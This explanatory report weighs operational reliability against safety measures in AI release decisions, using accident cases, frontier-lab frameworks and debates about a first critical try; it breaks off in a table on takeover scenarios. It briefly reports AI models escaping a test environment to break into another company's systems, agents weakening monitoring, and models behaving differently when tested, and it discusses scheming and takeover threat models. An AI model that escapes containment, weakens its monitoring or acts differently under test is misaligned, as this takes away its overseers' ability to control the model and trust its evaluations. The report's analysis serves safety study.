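# Operational Reliability and Safety Measures in AI Release Decisions

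## What reliability and safety each ask of an AI system

Every developer of an AI model faces a release decision, which covers whether to release the model and, if so, when, to whom and in what form. Much of the difficulty comes from two demands on the same system. People who use it want operational reliability, meaning that it does its job consistently, on time and without interruption under real conditions. People who might be harmed by its mistakes or misuse (often the same people) have an interest in safety measures, meaning anything a developer adds to prevent or limit harm, such as a test, filter, monitor, permission check, access limit or delay. Many safety measures slow a system down or block part of its work, and safety concerns sometimes stop a release outright. In autumn 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News reported in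 *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model fell short of the company's standard for keeping to what users had authorised.

Operational demand is the pressure to keep a system available, fast, cheap, useful or on schedule. It comes from customers, budgets and competitors' launch dates.

In this report, a model is the trained program itself, and a system is the model together with the chat window, content filters and other software around it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as giving answers. It edits files, runs code or uses websites with little or no supervision. An agent's scope is the set of actions its user has authorised.

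Some responses to risk are not safety measures. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) use "mitigation" only for steps that make harm less likely or less severe, which excludes arrangements that only transfer or accept the risk. Insurance against a data leak may be prudent, but it isn't a mitigation in this sense because it doesn't protect the data.

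### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has spent her career on accidents in complex systems, argues that a system can be unsafe even if it never fails. She calls the opposite view one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Because reliability is defined by a specification and safety by losses, a system can have either property without the other.

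Her best-known case is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on arrival. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software followed its specification by treating these signals as a touchdown, and it shut off the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as designed, but the designers had overlooked how they would interact, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

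A whole system can also be reliable but unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. Similarly, a chatbot that answers every chemistry question promptly and correctly, including how to make a nerve agent, is reliable but dangerous.

A coding agent that asks for permission before every command, and halts if nobody replies within a minute, is safe but unreliable. It will rarely damage anything, but it will also rarely finish a task if the user steps away. Engineers sometimes choose a milder form of this on purpose, called fail-safe design, in which the system enters a harmless state when something goes wrong instead of carrying on.

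Leveson distinguishes a system's requirements, which come from its purpose, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving that purpose. A chemical plant's purpose is to make chemicals, and not harming its neighbours is a constraint on how it does so. For an AI agent, completing the task is the requirement, and staying within scope is one of the constraints.

The distinction between reliability and safety is less clear for AI than for a spacecraft, because nobody writes down a full specification of what a general-purpose model should do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines reliability more loosely, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. By this definition, much harmful behaviour is also unreliable, since few people intend their agent to cause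 damage. But a system can still be reliable and unsafe, as when it helps a user make a nerve agent because he intended it to.

### Where they agree and where they collide

For many failures, reliability and safety do not conflict. If an agent told to tidy a project folder deletes files its user still needs, it has failed at the job and caused harm. A confirmation step before deletions helps with both problems, and a company would want one even if it cared only about customer satisfaction. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions researchers asked, and making such answers more accurate also makes them safer. The overlap is larger for agents, because they act directly and leave people fewer chances to catch an error before it does damage.

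Reliability and safety start to conflict when a safety measure has to be applied before anyone knows whether there is a problem. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions will also block some questions from students and vaccine researchers. A test that takes three weeks postpones a launch by three weeks even if the model passes. In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledged that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

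The conflict is subtler within a single agent. An agent has to persist past obstacles to be useful, but if it works around every obstacle, it will eventually work around one that someone put there on purpose. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this to journalists as a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness.

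Reliability and safety can also conflict in older technologies. Leveson notes that the most effective protections against accidentally detonating a nuclear weapon also make it less likely to detonate when intended. Air traffic controllers can move more aircraft by letting them fly closer together, but this raises the risk of collision. Safety measures can also conflict with each other. An automated train's doors must stay shut unless the train is at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. A comparable problem for AI would be a monitor that can halt an agent instantly, which is a sensible protection but could do harm if it halted the agent halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another.

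Operational demands can also weaken a safety measure that everyone accepts. On the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the first officer normally stayed on deck until a crew member had closed the doors. On the day the ship capsized, he had gone back to the wheelhouse before departure to keep to the schedule, as was common practice.

### False alarms, misses and failures that last

Any measure that sorts the dangerous from the harmless can raise a false alarm, which stops something harmless, or miss something harmful and let it through. For example, a misuse classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers. Suppose one screens a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and it catches 95 of those but wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200. Even with these good figures, it would block about 5,000 harmless requests a day to stop 95 dangerous ones,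 so roughly 98% of the requests it blocked would be harmless. The developer could annoy fewer customers by making the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more dangerous requests, and only a better classifier would reduce both errors at once.

When it is unclear whether an AI system is acting safely, somebody has to decide whether to risk stopping it needlessly or letting a dangerous activity continue. OpenAI's August 2026 rules for its own research are unusually explicit about this. When the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and accepts that some pauses will be needless.

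How much interruption to accept depends on the harm a miss would cause. A failure is reversible if people can repair the harm and correct the system afterwards. Developers often correct a system through a rollback, replacing the deployed version with an earlier one. A failure is irreversible if nobody can undo the harm or if it takes away the ability to correct the system. A death is irreversible, and so, in practice, is the publication of someone's medical history. Reversibility also depends on the circumstances. If an agent deletes a folder, the failure is reversible when there is a backup but may be irreversible otherwise.

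The extreme case is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. The disagreement matters to release decisions because of what some writers call the first critical try, the first deployment in which a failure would prevent any further attempt.

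Engineers have traditionally learned from accidents, an approach Leveson calls "fly-fix-fly". She thinks that as single losses grow larger, engineers increasingly need to supplement this approach with efforts to prevent the first accident. For example, a spacecraft that can take ten years and up to a billion dollars to build may be lost in a few minutes.

### Forms of release

Developers can release an AI system to different degrees. The table orders the forms of release from the one a developer can most easily withdraw to the one it cannot withdraw.

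| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff of the company that built it, before or instead of a public release | Stop it without cutting off a customer |
| Restricted access | Approved users, or users with approved purposes | Withdraw access from one user or all of them |
| Staged release | Successively larger groups, or users who receive successively more abilities, with a check before each step | Halt at the current step or go back one |
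| General release through the company's servers | Anyone who signs up | Change, roll back or switch off the model for everyone |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Publish a better version, but not recall the old one |

ITPro reported that Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos only to approved organisations. General release takes several forms. Some companies let people use a model only through an app, others let outside programmers send it requests from their own software, and others let customers adjust it with further training. In all three, the model stays on servers the company controls. Releasing open weights lets people download the model itself, and Bengio and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible: websites can take their copies down, but anyone who has already downloaded the model keeps it and can remove its safeguards.

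The table is ordered by how much control the developer has over the model, not by how much harm the model can do. Internal deployment is at the top, yet in summer 2026 OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop its models afterwards but could not undo the break-in.

### How a large developer decides

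Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Usually, if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests each new frontier model for three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It chose these partly because the harm would be severe, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and partly because the harm would be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Each kind has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards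 before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

Staff then test the safeguards. The results of both rounds of tests go to an internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that this group assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership approves or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The first "Critical" rating under this process came in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had crossed that threshold for cyberattacks and needed stronger safeguards for release.

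The people who approve a release therefore work for the company that wants to sell the product. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable. They also warn that tests have become less dependable, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

Law has begun to affect the process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) set out how the company's practices match new requirements in California and the European Union. The checks have also moved earlier. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against large-scale misuse and misalignment during external deployment.

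### Four views

People who agree on these terms still disagree about what happens when reliability and safety conflict, and about what a developer should do. Some hold that developers will sacrifice safety measures, because operational demand is constant and immediate while the harm those measures prevent is uncertain and mostly invisible. Others argue that safeguards have to work before the first critical try, because a sufficiently bad failure would leave no chance for a second. Advocates of gradual release reply that developers learn what goes wrong mainly by putting systems into use, and that small steps keep the failures small enough to learn from. Still others stress that delay harms the people whom the system would have helped and may give less careful developers the lead.

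## The view that safety measures give way to operational demands

The strongest evidence for this view comes from safety science, the study of accidents in industries such as shipping, chemicals and spaceflight. Several of the field's best-known researchers concluded that safeguards can gradually weaken while everyone involved is doing an ordinary job under ordinary pressure, so the view does not require reckless managers.

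### How practice drifts towards danger

The most influential account is Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The company loses too much money to survive past the first edge, the work is more than staff will put up with past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third.

Instructions never settle every detail of a job, so workers choose how and when to do much of it, which is why civil servants can strike simply by following their rules to the letter. As conditions change, workers try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Workers prefer the variations that take less effort, and managers encourage the ones that cost less. Both preferences push practice away from overwork and bankruptcy, and so towards the edge of safety. If practice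 crosses that edge and nobody can recover, there is an accident.

Staff can see costs and workload every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to the limit of safe operation. This is partly because of defence in depth, a design strategy in which several safeguards protect against the same accident. Suppose a plant has two independent gas alarms, each of which misses one leak in 100. Together they miss only one in 10,000. If one department switches off its alarm because of false alarms, the chance of missing a leak rises a hundredfold. Staff notice little change, though, because the other alarm still catches nearly every leak. The second department may then switch off its own alarm for the same reason, relying on the first department's alarm. Rasmussen concludes that layered safeguards are likely to degenerate over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

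Rasmussen saw this pattern in the capsizing of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge, where the first officer's absence from the deck was only one of the causes. A shipyard had added equipment to the ferry, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. Managers had also moved it to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and they were putting the crew under time pressure. People in different departments made these choices, and none of them could see the whole situation. He argues that in such cases, preventing the final error would probably only have postponed the accident.

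*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* later reproduced the drift in computer simulations of various scenarios. This shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent, but because the simulations were built on his assumptions, they can't show how often real organisations behave this way.

### Why removing a safeguard looks sensible

The drift is harder to stop because the steps don't look foolish at the time. For example, a safety measure might cost $1,000 a day and prevent an accident that would cost $100 million. Without the measure, the accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day. The average loss is then $10,000 a day, so the measure is worth ten times what it costs.

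Now suppose 100 managers each remove it. Each manager's chance of getting through a year without an accident is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>365</sup>, or about 96%, so about 96 of them would finish the year with $365,000 saved and no accident. Together, the 100 would save $36.5 million and cause accidents costing ten times as much on average, but few would learn this from their own results. A manager who changed jobs after three years would still have a 90% chance of a clean record.

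The year without an accident is also very weak evidence that the measure was useless. Suppose the manager starts out thinking it equally likely that the measure prevents accidents at this rate and that it does nothing. After a year with neither the measure nor an accident, she should still put the chance that it was useful at about 49%.

So far the manager has been making a mistake, because the company would be better off keeping the measure. But if the company would pay less than $10 million of the damage, and neighbours or customers would bear the rest, the company would profit from removing the measure even in the long run. This could easily be true of the worst harms from AI, since few companies could pay for damage on the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe.

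### Challenger and the acceptance of warning signs

Real managers have a harder task than the one in the example, because nobody tells them that the daily risk is 1 in 10,000. They have to judge it from experience. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how experience can mislead managers in the case of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 with seven people aboard.

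Engineers had known for some time that there was a problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) recounts that they responded with repeated fixes, such as adding a heat-resistant putty as a further sealant. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes normal practice.

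Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes a conference call held the evening before *Challenger* was due to make the 25th shuttle flight. The overnight forecast was 22°F (−5.5°C), and 34 people in three places discussed the cold. Engineers from Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, warned that low temperatures endangered the seals. According to Hond, they did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that it was unsafe to fly. After 24 flights, the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was dangerous, whereas a more cautious organisation would have asked the managers to prove that it was safe.

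Vaughan spent ten years on the records of the Challenger launch and concluded that it was a mistake made by people who had come to see the risk as normal. She rejected the view that managers had knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew. The official inquiry and the press took that view, according to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her 1996 book. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government website about patient safety, lists two causes she identified besides the schedule. Different parts of the organisation kept knowledge to themselves, and staff played down or explained away test results they didn't want.

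Vaughan's account is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that NASA simply put its schedule ahead of safety. Her account is also more worrying in one respect, because NASA could not have solved the problem by hiring more scrupulous managers.

### Efficiency and thoroughness

Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, thinks all work involves some trade-off of this kind. In his efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, people divide limited time and effort between preparing for an activity and carrying it out. Nobody can maximise both, and an activity that lacks a minimum of either will fail. His slogan is that things that go right sometimes go wrong. For example, a tester with two days to read 5,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work will have to skim most of them. This will usually do no harm, but the habit will eventually cause her to miss something important.

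Hollnagel expects people to lean towards thoroughness over efficiency when safety and quality are their main concerns, and towards efficiency when output is. Many organisations ask for both at once. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013), a set of slides, gives the example of a European air traffic programme that pursues safety, environmental performance, capacity and low costs together. The people doing the work in such a programme have to settle the conflicts between these goals, usually case by case and under time pressure.

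### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

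| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The system reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.8 | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, but not one in the car's path |
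| 1.5 | 43.8 | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system identified an emergency and began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

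Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or too abruptly. During that second, the system was supposed to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained afterwards, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed, but only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even if braking harder would reduce the speed of impact.

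Uber said it added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. This was a legitimate safety concern as well as an operational one, since other drivers may run into the back of a car that brakes hard for no reason. But Uber dealt with false alarms by weakening the response to real ones, and it relied on the operator to compensate.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because both companies considered the systems incompatible, not because of false alarms. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the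 other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, so the two companies could have fixed the incompatibility earlier.

The other missing protection was a second employee. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried one person to watch the road and another to log unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to simplify the logging, which let it run more test cars. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera pointing at her, but its managers rarely checked the recordings.

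The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and oversight, and for doing too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It found that the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing also contributed. In separate findings, the NTSB concluded that Uber had made testing on public roads riskier by designing the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's protections without fully replacing them.

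Much of this fits Rasmussen's account. Uber weakened three protections for three separate reasons, and together these decisions left one distracted person as the last defence. Its test cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and a record like that makes a rare danger easy to dismiss. The fit is imperfect because only the loss of the second employee was clearly a change over time, while the braking rules were part of the system's design.

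Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it had brought back the second employee, kept Volvo's braking switched on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also lowered its maximum testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, so this does not prove that the delay was unnecessary at the original speed.

An AI system can also weaken safeguards without a manager's decision. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring.

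### Organisations that keep both

All of these cases are failures, which weakens the argument. Researchers who start with an accident and work backwards will nearly always find a shortcut, because people take shortcuts everywhere. Suppose 1,000 plants cut the same corner and ten of them have accidents. Investigators will find the shortcut at all ten but have no reason to visit the other 990. Accident reports also miss the organisations that came under the same pressure and kept their safeguards.

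According to Routledge's description of his book *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel similarly criticises his own field, accident research, for neglecting normal work on the assumption that success and failure have different origins. He thinks both come from how people adjust to their circumstances. If so, the fact that such an adjustment preceded an accident does not by itself show that it was a bad one.

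Rasmussen also did not think that safety must always give way. He credited safety campaigns with much of the high level of safety that industry had reached by the 1990s, though he warned that they work only while they keep up the pressure. He was sceptical of widening the safety margin, because people adapt and use up the extra room. He preferred to make the limit of safe operation visible and let staff practise working near it, which he thought might also improve efficiency. His evidence supports the claim that safeguards erode unless something continually counteracts the erosion, which is weaker than the claim that they always give way.

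Some organisations do seem to resist operational pressure for long periods. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high-reliability organisations. These included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop aircraft from landing. In one often-repeated story, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where it might have wrecked a jet engine. Commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and formally commended the sailor the next day.

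That report considerably disrupted the carrier's operations, but the sailor suffered no penalty for it. When the safeguard was removed, by contrast, the manager gained from a decision that was bad for everyone else. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts resembles the carrier's response, because staff know in advance that the company won't hold a needless pause against them.

It is unclear how well the comparison carries over to AI developers. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations already known for succeeding, so their work, like accident studies, can't show how common success is. A navy also has no competitor trying to release the same product first. Its crews had decades to learn how to run a flight deck, whereas AI developers work with a technology that changes every few months. Rasmussen considered rapid technological change dangerous in itself, because management adapts more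 slowly than technology, and law more slowly still.

### Whether careful operation is enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that an AI company can compete and still be careful enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He says that how easily criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and on how its developers test them. He also says that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He accepts that the risks will never be zero, but writes that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

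Amodei acknowledges commercial pressure and calls the race to the bottom "very real", but he thinks a company can set off a "race to the top" against it. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In Rasmussen's terms, the market itself would then push companies away from the safety edge, without a campaign by management.

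Amodei also thinks that care takes time. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He was reacting partly to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and he noted that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, one use he saw for the extra time was "operational excellence", or running things well from day to day.

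The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took up that phrase and called Amodei's position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He objects that Amodei asserts the central claim without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems apart from their economic and social effects. But he finds no explanation of why the same approach should work for much more capable systems. The recruitment example is evidence that good practices can spread between companies, but not that those practices are good enough. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and adds that a company that leads in order to set an example also encourages the others to go faster.

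The two disagree less about Anthropic's competence than about how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that if the world mainly needs operational excellence and companies that care about safety, Anthropic has some operations to fix but could probably meet that need. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

Amodei responds to that possibility by promising that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would find out in time, or that it would stop if it did. Rasmussen's work gives some support to the first doubt, because people under pressure often can't see how close they are to the limits of safe operation.

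## The view that an irreversible failure leaves only one attempt

A company that finds out too late that its safeguards were inadequate can usually do better next time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has warned about advanced AI for about two decades, argues that this will eventually stop being true. He is mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and with alignment, the task of giving an AI goals that its makers would endorse. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

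Yudkowsky made the argument briefly in June 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. In May 2026, he devoted a post to it, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

### The argument

The two versions together come to five steps:

1. There will be a first critical try, a deployment in which failure would end all further attempts.
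2. Everything developers learn before then comes from systems whose failures people could survive.
3. Developers will therefore have to rely on those lessons in conditions that nobody has tested.
4. Those conditions will be very different, and developers understand AI too poorly to predict what the differences will do.
5. So the first critical try will probably fail, unless developers come to understand AI much better beforehand.

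If the first step is true, the next two follow with little further argument, since nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Most of the disagreement is about how different the conditions will be and how much the difference matters.

Yudkowsky compares the problem to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. A dishonest borrower would repay the ten dollars, because it isn't worth stealing. Similarly, an AI that could not take over has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point in a comment on the post. He asked readers to imagine a spacecraft whose software behaves differently whenever astronauts are on board, and whose engineers can't read the code. Unlike ordinary spacecraft, AI models can increasingly detect when someone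 is testing them.

Yudkowsky's 2022 list adds that some problems may not arise until systems are very capable. His example is an AI that deliberately deceives its developers by appearing more aligned than it is. If this problem appears about halfway through the order in which problems arise, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would need to predict all of the dangerous ones, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that still worked in more powerful systems.

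In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for a proof of safety. He also thinks alignment is solvable in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he thinks they lack the usual way of writing that textbook, which is to try things, fail and try again.

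A commenter asked whether this makes every extinction threat a one-attempt problem, since extinction is always irreversible. Another answered that a try is critical when the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. If an asteroid is approaching and there is time to send two missions, the second is still possible after the first fails, so the first is not a critical try even though the asteroid sets a time limit. Launching a superintelligence would be a critical try, because it could stop people from launching a better one.

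### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's main historical examples are failures by serious people with large budgets. He chose them to answer people who think software updates, careful preparation or gradual progress would give developers more than one attempt.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Nobody could go and repair it, but its designers had prepared for such problems by letting it receive new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut off the radio link, which was the only way to send a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

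Yudkowsky argues that the radio link did not change the underlying problem, which was that the lander was out of reach. A rollback has the same weakness, because it protects a developer only while the developer still controls the system and can tell that something is wrong with it.

Commenters questioned how much the example shows. One pointed out that the error came from Earth, where more careful checking could have caught it, unlike a danger that only the attempt can reveal. Another said the engineers were short of time, because a battery of that type doesn't survive a complete discharge. Viking 1 is therefore better evidence that correction channels are fragile than that some failures can't be foreseen.

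The Mars Observer is a better example of an unforeseen failure. NASA launched it in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million, and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months, and exploded when the propulsion system came back into use. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, and could test a spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

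Yudkowsky thinks this knowledge is why the mission came so close to succeeding. He adds that AI developers understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood valves and fuel.

Figures that a former aerospace engineer gave in the comments suggest how much repetition helps. Through about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, which are very small satellites built from standard parts, either never made contact after launch or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%. The engineer attributed most of the drop to companies that launched many identical satellites and to universities that bought parts that had already flown successfully. So a launch can be more or less of a first attempt, and a new satellite made of proven parts is less of a first attempt than a satellite with a new engine.

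The third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to stop a German invasion. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up their own troops. In May 1940, the Germans came through faster than that, and France fell.

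Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that gradual change does not guarantee a chance to learn. The invasion was gradual in that one unit crossed the border after another, but France could not build a better defensive line between the first unit and the second. The war also consisted of many battles, most of which France could have lost and recovered from, but it had only one attempt at the war as a whole. He also gives the example of a start-up that can redesign its shoe many times but may only have enough money to launch one business.

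Several commenters said that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of the Maginot Line. One, citing military historians, said it was meant to push any German attack into the Low Countries, where the French army could fight a single decisive battle. By this account, the line worked but the army lost the battle. Another commenter pointed to Eben-Emael, a Belgian fortress guarding a key bridge, which German troops took by surprise with gliders and a new portable explosive. Neither correction affects the claim that France had no second chance. Yudkowsky can also point out that French commanders ignored war games suggesting the Germans might come through the Ardennes.

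A different comment raised a stronger objection, which was that Germany also had only one attempt at its invasion and succeeded. Having a single attempt therefore doesn't make failure likely. In a war, each side only has to make fewer mistakes than the other, whereas a space probe has to survive everything that could go wrong. Yudkowsky's argument requires alignment to be more like the space probe, and the analogies alone can't show that it is.

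The post also says that even the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl had a written theory of why it was safe. A commenter replied that at least two people had worked out, in classified reports, how such a reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. According to this comment, the authorities considered the technical fix too expensive and instead wrote a rule against approaching those conditions. But the control system didn't display the number that operators needed to follow the rule, and a computer in a separate building had to calculate it. If this is right, the disaster fits Rasmussen's account of operational pressure better than it fits an argument about the limits of knowledge.

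### Carlsmith on when a critical try is dangerous

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, analysed the idea of a first critical try in 2024. He defined an act as a critical try with respect to an assumption if the act relies on it and would lead to an unacceptable failure if the assumption were false. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because if the water were poisoned, the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because bottled water is almost never poisoned, and a critical try is a concern only when failure is reasonably likely.

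Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes do complicated things correctly on the first critical try, as with the Moon landing. Engineers usually manage this by practising in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one. He thinks the real worry about AI is that such practice won't work, perhaps because the systems will actively resist attempts to discover their motives. That claim is separate from the claim that there is only one attempt, and it needs its own evidence.

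The success of a risky attempt doesn't always depend on skill, either. Suppose a company can't tell whether its model is scheming (pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later). If its training methods never produce schemers, the release would be safe even though nobody at the company knew how to prevent scheming. Releasing the model without knowing whether it was scheming would still be reckless.

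Carlsmith then asks when the first critical try would come. He ties it to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans, and distinguishes four forms this could take.

| Advantage | How humans would lose | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent takes over without help from other agents | Good enough to be worth aiming for, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one AI |
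| Coordination | Several agents take over by acting together | Worse, but people could stop the agents from coordinating, or rely less on AI to control AI |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Worst, because preventing coordination is not enough |
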